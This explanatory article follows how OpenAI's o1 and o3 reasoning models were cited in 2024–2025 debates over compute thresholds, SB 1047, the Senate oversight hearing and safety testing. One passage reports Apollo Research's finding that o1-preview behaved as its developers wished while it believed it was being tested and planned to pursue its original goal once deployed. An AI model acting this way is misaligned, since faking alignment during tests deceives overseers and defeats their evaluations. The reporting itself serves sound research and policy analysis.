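# How OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models were used in AI policy arguments, 2024–2025

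## The two models, the rules in force, and the argument built on them

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December. Both scored well above earlier models on tests of mathematics, science, programming and abstract puzzles, and OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to training them to write out long stretches of working before answering. At the time, governments were deciding how to regulate the most capable AI systems, and the leading proposals sorted models by the amount of computation used to train them. Different people cited o1 and o3 as evidence for passing safety laws at once, dropping the rules based on computation, regulating companies instead of models, or tightening controls on chip exports.

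### How a reasoning model works

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it can predict each next fragment of text well across a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and makes the successful ones more likely. Before o1, RL on language models mostly meant collecting people's opinions of answers and training the model to favor the ones they liked.

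With o1, OpenAI shifted reinforcement learning (RL) to hard problems. *How far can reasoning models scale*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, outlines the method: the developer gives an ordinary pretrained model difficult problems and feedback on its solutions. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can check the answers. The model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer, and RL shapes that text. A language model trained this way is called a reasoning model. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that the model had learned to catch its own mistakes, split tricky steps into simpler ones and change approach when one failed.

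For example, a model that answers at once may be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6, add the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6, and print 41. A model that writes a chain of thought may start with the same sum, then notice that the eight multiples of 12 were counted twice and correct the answer to 33. It might also list the cases up to 24 as a check.

o3 runs checks of this sort on programming problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by a team at OpenAI, prints a case in which o3 wrote a slow but dependable program alongside its fast one and compared the two on random strings of one to four letters. Engineers had built similar checks by hand for an earlier version of o1 that they tuned for a programming olympiad. In o3 the habit came out of RL.

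A model produces text a fragment at a time and does arithmetic for every fragment, so a long chain of thought takes far more computation than a one-line reply. The computation a model uses while answering is called test-time compute (many sources write "inference compute"). Developers can also use more of it by drawing many answers to one question and choosing among them. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, scored 12%.

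OpenAI published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on this exam rose with the compute spent on RL and with test-time compute. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each further step up in accuracy required multiplying the compute, which soon becomes expensive. The first chart's label has caused some confusion because OpenAI used "train-time compute" to mean compute spent in the RL stage. In regulation, training compute normally means the total number of arithmetic operations in pretraining and post-training together.

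### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI described o1's training method in general terms and published almost no figures. The o1 system card, a safety document that OpenAI (2024) updated for the full model on 5 December, lists three kinds of training data: public data such as web pages and scientific literature, non-public data from partners (paywalled archives, for instance) and datasets built in-house. It also reports "large-scale reinforcement learning". Neither the card nor the September announcement gives o1's size or training compute, or identifies the pretrained model OpenAI started from.

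When OpenAI wrote in the card that "the base model remained the same", it was comparing two late versions of o1, a near-final one and the one released on 5 December. The phrase is easy to misread as an admission that o1 is an older model with new post-training, but it does not show whether o1 shares its pretraining with GPT-4o.

OpenAI also hid the chains of thought and showed o1 users a model-written summary instead. It publicly cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to keep the raw text free of training pressure so that staff could monitor it for misbehaviour.

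Slightly more is known about o3. According to the programming paper, it was trained with "significantly greater compute resources than o1" and improved because of further RL. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese explained that the o-series models were still "just" large language models with RL added, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. When o3 was released to the public in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning".

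Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI's tenfold increase in training compute almost certainly refers to the RL stage alone. In a chart from the company's launch broadcast, the earliest version of o1 has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores around 25% on the AIME. A model with so little training in total would probably do very badly on that exam, so Epoch infers that the axis leaves out pretraining. The inference is a good one, but the presenters never explained the axis.

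Stanford CRFM grades AI developers on openness. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, awards no points for disclosure of training compute, cost, size and architecture, or the model from which o3 derives. Outsiders could see that o1 and o3 did better on tests and that OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, but they could not work out from published figures how much pretraining the models were built on, or whether either was above a legal compute threshold.

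### Why lawmakers counted operations

Those legal lines are training-compute thresholds. Duties apply to models trained with more than a certain number of operations, usually written in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that pace, 10,000 of these chips would need roughly a year to reach 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips for such a run would cost about $70 million.

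Legislators wanted to identify models that might be dangerous early enough to act. Testing a model's abilities requires a model that is at least partly trained, but developers can estimate training compute before they start, from the planned size of the model and its data. A cloud provider can confirm the figure afterwards without seeing the code. Developers also have a reason not to evade a compute threshold, because cutting compute and changing nothing else produces a worse model. And since large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

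Compute thresholds also rest on scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text shrink along a fairly smooth curve as training compute grows. Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk through three correlations: more compute tends to go with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They concede that all three are loose and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore propose using a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for inspection, with tests of the model then determining which precautions its developer must take.

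Two of their judgements bear directly on o1. First, they advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They reasoned that scaling laws described pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that measuring each version would be a heavy burden. They knew that post-training could improve capability a great deal, by some estimates as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but thought tests of the finished model should detect this. Second, they thought pretraining might become less decisive, but expected any such change to be gradual.

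### The thresholds in September 2024

The American rule came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing models above the threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were temporary, to be used until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones. This part of the order required developers to report on their models but did not require a licence or ban release. The Commerce Department published a draft of the detailed reporting rule in the same week that o1-preview came out,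 according to Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of this applied yet in September 2024, because the article took effect on 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*).

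The EU's drafters disagreed with Heim and Koessler about what to count. The AI Act's explanatory preamble, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, counts the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On a plain reading, that includes the kind of RL OpenAI used for o1. The drafters also let the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

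California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was on the governor's desk when o1-preview appeared. Under the bill's text, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model was "covered" if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The compute threshold followed Biden's order, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental, so the dollar threshold could have been the harder one to reach. A state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027.

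SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than the executive order did. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, build in a way to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

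The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, but it applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. It would not have applied to a developer who pretrained a model well below 10^26 operations and then improved it with RL. Whether the RL counted towards the main threshold of 10^26 depended on the meaning of "trained", and the executive order had the same ambiguity. The computation a released model uses to answer its users did not count towards any of the three thresholds.

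### Timeline

- 12 September 2024: OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, wrote that "We're no longer bottlenecked by pretraining", and his colleague Miles Brundage wrote that the new kind of scaling had implications for governance. Transformer quoted both that week.
- 17 September 2024: A subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee held a hearing on AI oversight. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists four witnesses, among them Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff.
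- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen days after o1-preview came out. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and costliest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.
- 5 December 2024: OpenAI released the full o1.
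- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announced o3's scores and opened applications for testing, a step that the survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also records. The public could not yet use the system, now generally known as o3-preview.
- 29 January 2025: An international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence written for governments.
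- 16 April 2025: OpenAI released o3 to the public. This was a different model from o3-preview, so the December scores do not automatically apply to it.

### The argument

The policy case that grew up around these models comes in several versions. They draw, in varying proportions, on four premises:

1. Capability jumped. o1 and o3 could do things that the best earlier models could not.
2. It jumped without larger pretraining. The gains came from post-training and test-time compute.
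3. The jump was not foreseen.
4. Existing or proposed rules would miss such jumps, because a model could become much more capable and stay below a training-compute threshold.

The first premise rests on test scores, which measure only part of a capability. After o1 beat experts with doctorates on a set of science questions, OpenAI cautioned that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

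The second premise has a weak form, that pretraining did not grow, and a strong form, that total training compute did not grow much either. People conflate the two. Only the strong form is a problem for a rule like the EU's, which counts post-training compute, and a company that increases its RL compute tenfold from one model to the next may not be able to keep the total down for long. Both forms are open to dispute because OpenAI has not disclosed o1's size or training details.

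The third premise depends largely on who failed to foresee what. Heim and Koessler had written that pretraining might become less important, but they did not expect a sudden change. The fourth depends on the second and on the wording of each law, and someone could accept it while believing that the whole development was predictable.

The conclusions drawn from these premises pull against each other. SB 1047 was at once a safety law and a law built on a compute threshold, so the same two models could serve as a reason to sign it and a reason to veto it. There are four main conclusions:

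- Governments should pass safety laws for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) now, because dangerous abilities may appear abruptly and unforeseen; this is the capability-surprise argument, and it leans on premises 1 and 3.
- Lawmakers should abandon training-compute thresholds, because premises 2 and 4 together mean that the thresholds no longer pick out the models that matter.
- Rules should attach to companies, through triggers such as research spending, because a large developer stays large whichever training method it adopts next; this is entity-based regulation.
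- The United States should tighten its export controls on advanced chips, because models that do better the longer they reason need those chips to answer questions as well as to train.

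## o1's test scores and the case for safety legislation

The capability-surprise argument was the first to reach lawmakers. OpenAI released o1-preview on a Thursday. Within days, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited it as a reason to enact SB 1047. The following Tuesday, William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI in February, described its achievements to a Senate subcommittee. Their claims come from two documents OpenAI published with the model: a page of test results and a system card on its risks.

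### What o1 scored

The AIME has 15 problems and is a qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% and 83% on the 2024 exam, and 93% (13.9 problems) when it generated 1,000 answers to each problem and a learned scoring function chose among them.

People usually repeated a ranking instead. OpenAI's opening sentence put o1 "among the top 500 students in the US", and both Transformer and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42* repeated this without mentioning that it was based on the score of 13.9, which o1 reached with a thousand tries and a good way of picking the best one. That score is a fair measure of what the model can do under those conditions, but neither students taking the exam nor customers using a chatbot work that way.

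Customers could not use the full o1 at all until December. The version they received in September, o1-preview, did noticeably worse on the AIME, as an appendix to OpenAI's page shows:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13% | 57% | 83% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics only | 60% | 89% | 93% |
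| GPQA Diamond, chemistry only | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

(The 12% that OpenAI's main text gives for GPT-4o on the AIME lies between the two figures in the appendix. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but it is too small to matter here.)

The claim that o1 beat people with PhDs comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer the questions, and they got just under 70% right. This claim is better supported than the one about the top 500 students, because o1 needed only one attempt per question to beat the experts, and even o1-preview scored higher than they did.

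The gains varied widely by subject, though. From GPT-4o to o1, physics scores rose by 33 points and biology scores by less than 8. Biology, the subject most relevant to concerns about biological weapons, improved least. The biology result also seems to rest on very few questions. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, the three models scored 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4%, which match 12, 14 and 13 correct answers out of 19. On that measure o1-preview beat o1, probably by chance.

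Codeforces runs online programming contests and rates the entrants. OpenAI simulated these contests, allowing ten submissions per problem, and o1 did better than 89% of human competitors.

I don't think presentation explains these results. With a single attempt, o1-preview, the version available to the public, did nearly five times as well as GPT-4o on the AIME. The argument's first premise, that capability jumped, is therefore sound for problems like these, which have short answers that a computer can check. When OpenAI had people compare replies to open-ended requests, they preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that mainly involve writing. OpenAI's page also compares o1 only with the company's own earlier model, and comparisons with rival models turned out to matter when governments ran their tests.

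### Saunders and the gold medal

Saunders told the senators that as a high-school student he had trained for years to enter a prestigious international programming contest. He said the new system, which "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal", had outdone him. He made the same claim in writing, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), and aloud, as recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024). He did not name the competition, but the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the only one on OpenAI's page that fits.

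OpenAI's account of that contest is less flattering. The company trained o1 further on programming and entered the result in the 2024 olympiad under the rules for human contestants, which allowed ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, the system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 to submit, using the published test cases, others written by a model, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points.

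In a second experiment, OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times what the rules allow, and the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold.

So the system Saunders described was a specially trained version of o1, and it did not win gold under contest rules. The starting point of the leap he described is also poorly supported. OpenAI published no olympiad result for any earlier model, although GPT-4o's 11th-percentile rank on Codeforces suggests that it would not have qualified. Saunders could have accurately told the Senate committee that a tuned version of o1 performed like a median contestant, which would still have been remarkable.

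Saunders could reply that contest rules don't matter, since someone misusing a model can make as many attempts as they like. That is right where checking an attempt takes almost no effort, as with most programs, so the 10,000-submission result is relevant to cyberattacks. It has little relevance to biology, where checking a single attempt can take weeks in a laboratory.

His claim to the senators in September 2024 that a model had already reached gold was also more premature than wrong. OpenAI later reported, in a paper on competitive programming, that o3 reached gold on the same problems within the normal limit of 50 submissions and without the olympiad-specific selection strategy.

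His second claim about o1 was more careful. He called it "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk" because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. That is close to OpenAI's wording in the system card, and Bengio also took up this finding.

### The first "medium" rating

The Financial Times reported on 13 September that OpenAI had acknowledged a greater risk of its models helping to create biological weapons. According to a repost of the article's opening, *OpenAI Acknowledges New Models Increase Risk of Misuse To Create Bioweapons* (2024), the company had rated the new models "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk* reports that Bengio responded by calling legislation such as SB 1047 urgent. He reasoned, according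 to Firstpost, that the risks will keep growing as models approach human-level general intelligence unless strong safety measures are in place. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Financial Times that the company was being particularly cautious with o1 and that the model did better than earlier ones on overall safety measures.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. The center covered o1 and the veto in the same issue of its newsletter. It wrote that o1's scores might represent a "step change in reasoning capabilities" and that the medium rating suggested a high rating "may not be far off". It also noted that a medium rating triggered none of OpenAI's safety commitments. The center did not argue in that issue that o1 in particular made SB 1047 necessary, a link that Bengio made explicitly.

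The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy under which the company rates its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. In the September system card, OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium for CBRN weapons and persuasion, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. In a report published in August, it had rated GPT-4o low for CBRN weapons.

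A model counts as medium risk if it gives experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. It counts as high risk if it gives such help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. The policy let OpenAI release o1-preview without special precautions if it was rated medium, but a high rating would have delayed the release until safeguards brought the risk back to medium.

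OpenAI had fairly good evidence that o1-preview could help experts. It worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents, to write long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Biologists with doctorates then compared the models' answers with those of human experts. They preferred o1-preview's answer to the expert's on accuracy 72% of the time, and GPT-4o's 52% of the time. In a smaller exercise, six biologists spent a week answering such questions with o1-preview's help. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, mostly because it sped up their searches, but it often invented citations. OpenAI ran both exercises on a version without the released model's safety training. The released model consistently refused to answer questions about some of the stages.

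For beginners the evidence was much thinner. OpenAI argued that creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. A laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory was still in development, so the company used multiple-choice tests as an early indicator. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written the following month, asked whether those tests could support the conclusion. They could do so only if they were clearly easier than coaching a beginner through laboratory work, and if o1-preview clearly failed them. The essay went through three:

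- **ProtocolQA** asks the model to find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. The final o1-preview scored 81%. Human experts with internet access had scored about 79%, a figure that OpenAI did not report.
- **The tacit knowledge test** asks for details that people usually learn only by doing the work or by knowing those who have. A near-final o1-preview scored about 69% and GPT-4o about 67%. OpenAI gave no human score, so outsiders could not tell whether 69% was a pass or a failure.
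- **Cloning Scenarios** asks about the results of long, multi-step experiments with DNA. Here o1-preview scored 39%, no better than GPT-4o and about halfway between guessing (20%) and experts (60%). The experts had specialised software, though, and o1-preview did not.

The ProtocolQA comparison somewhat favors the model over an individual expert, because OpenAI scored the model's most common answer out of 32. Cloning Scenarios has only 33 questions, so a single answer moves the score by about three percentage points. Neither detail is enough to support OpenAI's conclusion. But the essay doesn't show that o1-preview could coach a beginner either, and its author argued that nobody, possibly including OpenAI, could tell from these tests whether it could.

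Researchers also disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemical syntheses needed for an explosive. I think this is only modest evidence about work with viruses, which poses different difficulties, but they also discuss past efforts to document virus production.

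OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that help for experts might be a "leading indicator of future developments", and its later ratings support this. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, which Hendrycks co-wrote for AI Frontiers in April 2025, puts o1 at about 87% on a test of hazardous knowledge where human experts score 60%. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the high level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In July, ten months after o1-preview, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as high for biology and chemistry because it might meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm (Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk*, 2025). The high rating was a precaution, not a finding that a novice had succeeded at anything, but the Center for AI Safety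 had made a good guess about the direction.

### What outside testers found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and a later version, close to the released model, on 3 September. It stopped testing six days later. METR studies whether models can carry out long computer tasks on their own. In its basic setup, o1-preview did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an already public model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. After METR adapted the setup, the two performed about equally well.

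METR declined to treat that as an upper limit on the model's abilities, because a small amount of adaptation had raised the results substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. It had the same difficulty with the full o1 in December, when it estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly. The haste is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it has no direct bearing on the CBRN rating because METR was not testing biology.

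Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, gave o1-preview a goal, strongly nudged it to pursue that goal, and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In some runs, the model acted as the developers wished while it believed it was being tested, and planned to return to the original goal once deployed. Apollo concluded that o1-preview had the basic abilities for simple scheming, but judged that it could not scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe. Later in September, Bengio cited o1's capacity for deception in a statement to Business Insider that called for "much stronger safety tests".

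The US and UK AI Safety Institutes both tested a version of the full o1 before its release on 5 December. They published their results on 18 December, more than eleven weeks after the SB 1047 veto, so nobody in the September debate could have used them. Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, found that overall o1 performed largely on a par with the models they compared it to, except for some extra ability in cybersecurity challenges involving cryptography.

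One of the comparison models, o1-preview, was also a reasoning model, so parity does not by itself mean that reasoning models had added nothing. The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, is more informative. The newer version of Sonnet solved 67% of UK AISI's software engineering tasks, while o1 solved 50%. On US AISI's machine-learning tasks, o1 achieved 48% of the best improvement that people had made, and the best comparison model achieved 49%.

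The cybersecurity results were mixed. US AISI gave the models ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, including three cryptography problems that no other model solved, while the best comparison model solved 35%. On UK AISI's easier challenges, o1 scored 79% and the best comparison model scored 90%. At the next difficulty level, the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), shows the two tied at 46%, but the institutes' web summary lists o1 at 36%. I could not reconcile the two figures, but neither shows a large improvement.

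The biology results are relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's multiple-choice tests. US AISI found the full o1 weaker than human experts on ProtocolQA, which suggests that taking the most common of 32 answers had raised o1-preview's score. On Cloning Scenarios, o1 matched the experts when US AISI gave it software for working with DNA and took the most common of 20 answers, though the software alone made little difference. Planned Obsolescence had speculated that a better setup might close the gap with experts on Cloning Scenarios. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

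US AISI wrote that it remained "uncertain" how o1's biological capabilities translated into real-world risk. Both institutes called their findings preliminary. They had limited time, and the version they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so a better-optimised one might have scored higher.

I think the outside tests are evidence against inferring danger from mathematics scores alone. AIME scores rose from 12% to 74%, but performance in hacking, practical biology and software work did not improve nearly as much. The tests are too weak to rule out a smaller jump in those areas, and results kept changing when someone improved the setup.

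### What the speakers asked for

Saunders asked for third-party testing before and after deployment, with the results shared. The evidence from o1 supports this request more than any of the others. An outside essayist supplied the human score that OpenAI left out, and a government laboratory got an expert-level result on a test where OpenAI had reported a clear shortfall. Testing after deployment also makes sense because people keep finding better ways to use a model once it is out. In its December system card, OpenAI described its evaluations as "a lower bound for potential risks".

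An opponent of legislation can argue from the same facts that voluntary testing works. OpenAI itself found the biological risk, published it, and let METR, Apollo and two governments test the model, though no law required it to. I take this seriously as evidence, but OpenAI also decided how long METR had for testing, and another company could decide not to allow outside testers at all.

Saunders's argument for whistleblower protection, by contrast, did not depend on o1. He wanted employees to have a clear point of contact and legal protection. According to the open letter attached to his testimony, ordinary protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. His evidence was what he had seen at OpenAI, including long periods when hundreds of employees could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

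He also endorsed an independent oversight body and transparency requirements, both part of a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The framework also calls for licensing companies that develop high-risk AI. His prepared testimony did not mention SB 1047. The o1 results do little to support licensing, but they help the case for transparency, since outsiders could find the flaws in OpenAI's reasoning only because the company had published so much of it.

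Bengio's case for SB 1047 is harder to judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the bill would have required developers to give their safety plans to California's attorney general, and that they could have faced liability for harm or imminent threats. o1 shows why someone might want such a law. OpenAI's risk rating for CBRN weapons rose from low to medium between one system card and the next, and only the company's own policy obliged it to stop if the rating reached high. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill in the week of o1-preview's release, arguing that companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

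However, releasing o1 would probably not have violated the bill's ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI judged that o1-preview gave limited help to people who were already experts. It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered o1, because OpenAI has never disclosed the model's training compute. The medium rating therefore supports having rules ready for a later model. It is weaker evidence that o1 needed them, and weaker still that a compute threshold was the right way to choose which models to cover.

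Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member who testified alongside Saunders, avoided most of these problems. Her opening statement did not mention o1. She argued that waiting is a poor policy because experts disagree about how quickly AI will progress and the companies admit the science is immature. This argument is less vivid than citing a gold medal, but it does not depend on benchmark scores that might later be corrected. She proposed transparency requirements, research on measuring AI, third-party audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and clearer liability.

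### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 twelve days after the hearing. He did not mention o1 in his veto message, and I have found no sign that the model influenced him. The legislature had already passed the bill when o1-preview came out, so o1 could have affected only his decision on whether to sign it.

In the message published by the Office of the Governor of California, Newsom contrasted regulating models by their cost and computation with evaluating "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He objected that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also feared that the bill would curtail innovation. He agreed that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but would not accept a solution without an "empirical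 trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi objected to the emphasis on how people use a system. He argued that if a developer builds a dangerous model and the law restricts only its uses, nobody can enforce those restrictions on the users or on the model. This seems right to me for biological weapons. A person asking a model for help with one would not be running a regulated high-risk service, and a rule about sensitive data or critical decisions would not apply to them.

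The o1 release contained evidence for Newsom's point about smaller models, although he did not use it. OpenAI gave the smaller o1-mini the same medium rating for CBRN weapons as o1-preview. Biologists preferred o1-mini's answers to those of human experts 67% of the time on accuracy, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. On how easily someone could carry out the procedure in a laboratory, they preferred its answers 80% of the time, a higher rate than o1-preview's. A law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could well have missed o1-mini. The policy writer Dean Ball also took o1 as a reason to doubt compute thresholds, whereas Bengio had taken it as a reason for Newsom to sign a bill that contained one.

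## o3's ARC-AGI score in scientific advice to governments

The 96 experts who wrote the first International AI Safety Report finished their text on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later OpenAI announced o3, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, added a short note about it before publication in January. He singled out o3's success on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. OpenAI had reached the score using a lot of computation and some training on similar puzzles, and the version of o3 it released four months later scored much lower.

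### The puzzles and the scoring

The computer scientist François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to measure how well people and machines learn unfamiliar rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple puzzle might show grids of scattered green shapes, each next to a copy in which the closed shapes are red and the open ones blue. People solve these puzzles by eye, but o3-preview handled only text, so it received the grids as characters.

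In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell explains why researchers like her valued ARC-AGI. A solver should need almost no training on such puzzles and should be able to infer a rule from one to four examples, using only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and position. Chollet also suggested that an intelligent solver would use little computation.

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand. Of these, 400 easy training puzzles and 400 harder evaluation puzzles are public. Another 100 are private and are used in a competition whose entries run without internet access. The remaining 100 are "semi-private". ARC Prize, the organization Chollet co-founded to run the competition, uses them to test commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles to the developer's servers. o3-preview's two headline scores come from the semi-private set.

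A solver may make two guesses at each puzzle, and its score is the share of puzzles it gets right. Some puzzles have more than one test grid, so a set of 100 puzzles can produce a score of 75.7%. Because the set is so small, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

Human scores depend on which puzzles are used. Mitchell cites an earlier estimate of about 85% for average people on part of the easy training set. The competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. o3-preview's best score of 87.5% is slightly above human level by the first measure and well below it by the second.

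Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that general language models had improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Programs built for the competition did much better. The best reached about 55% on the private puzzles in 2024, and Chollet noted that a large combination of low-compute entries could now score 81%. Specialized methods were therefore already close to solving the test by December 2024, and the news was that a general-purpose model had overtaken them.

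### Six attempts or a thousand

ARC Prize ran o3-preview at two levels of computation that OpenAI chose. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. As Mitchell understands it, the attempts were independent and the system submitted the most common answer. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the model scored 82.8% and 91.5% at the same two settings.

According to ARC Prize, o3-preview used 172 times as much compute in the high-compute run as in the low-compute run. An average attempt took about 56,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in both runs, so the extra compute went into making about 171 times as many attempts, not into longer reasoning. The extra attempts raised the score by 12 points, or roughly 1.6 points for each doubling of compute.

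The cost is much less certain, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview and it therefore has no price. ARC Prize has changed its estimate twice:

| Date of estimate | Price assumed | Six attempts, per puzzle | 1,024 attempts, per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | provisional | about $20 | not published |
| March 2025 | that of o1-pro | about $200 | not published |
| December 2025 | that of o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

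Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded one of the original cost figures, $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's table now lists $66,772 for the same run, so that row still seems to use the March price. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), one of the outsiders who estimated the cost of the 1,024-attempt run, had put it at about $3,000 per puzzle and, after the March revision, presumed that it had risen to $30,000.

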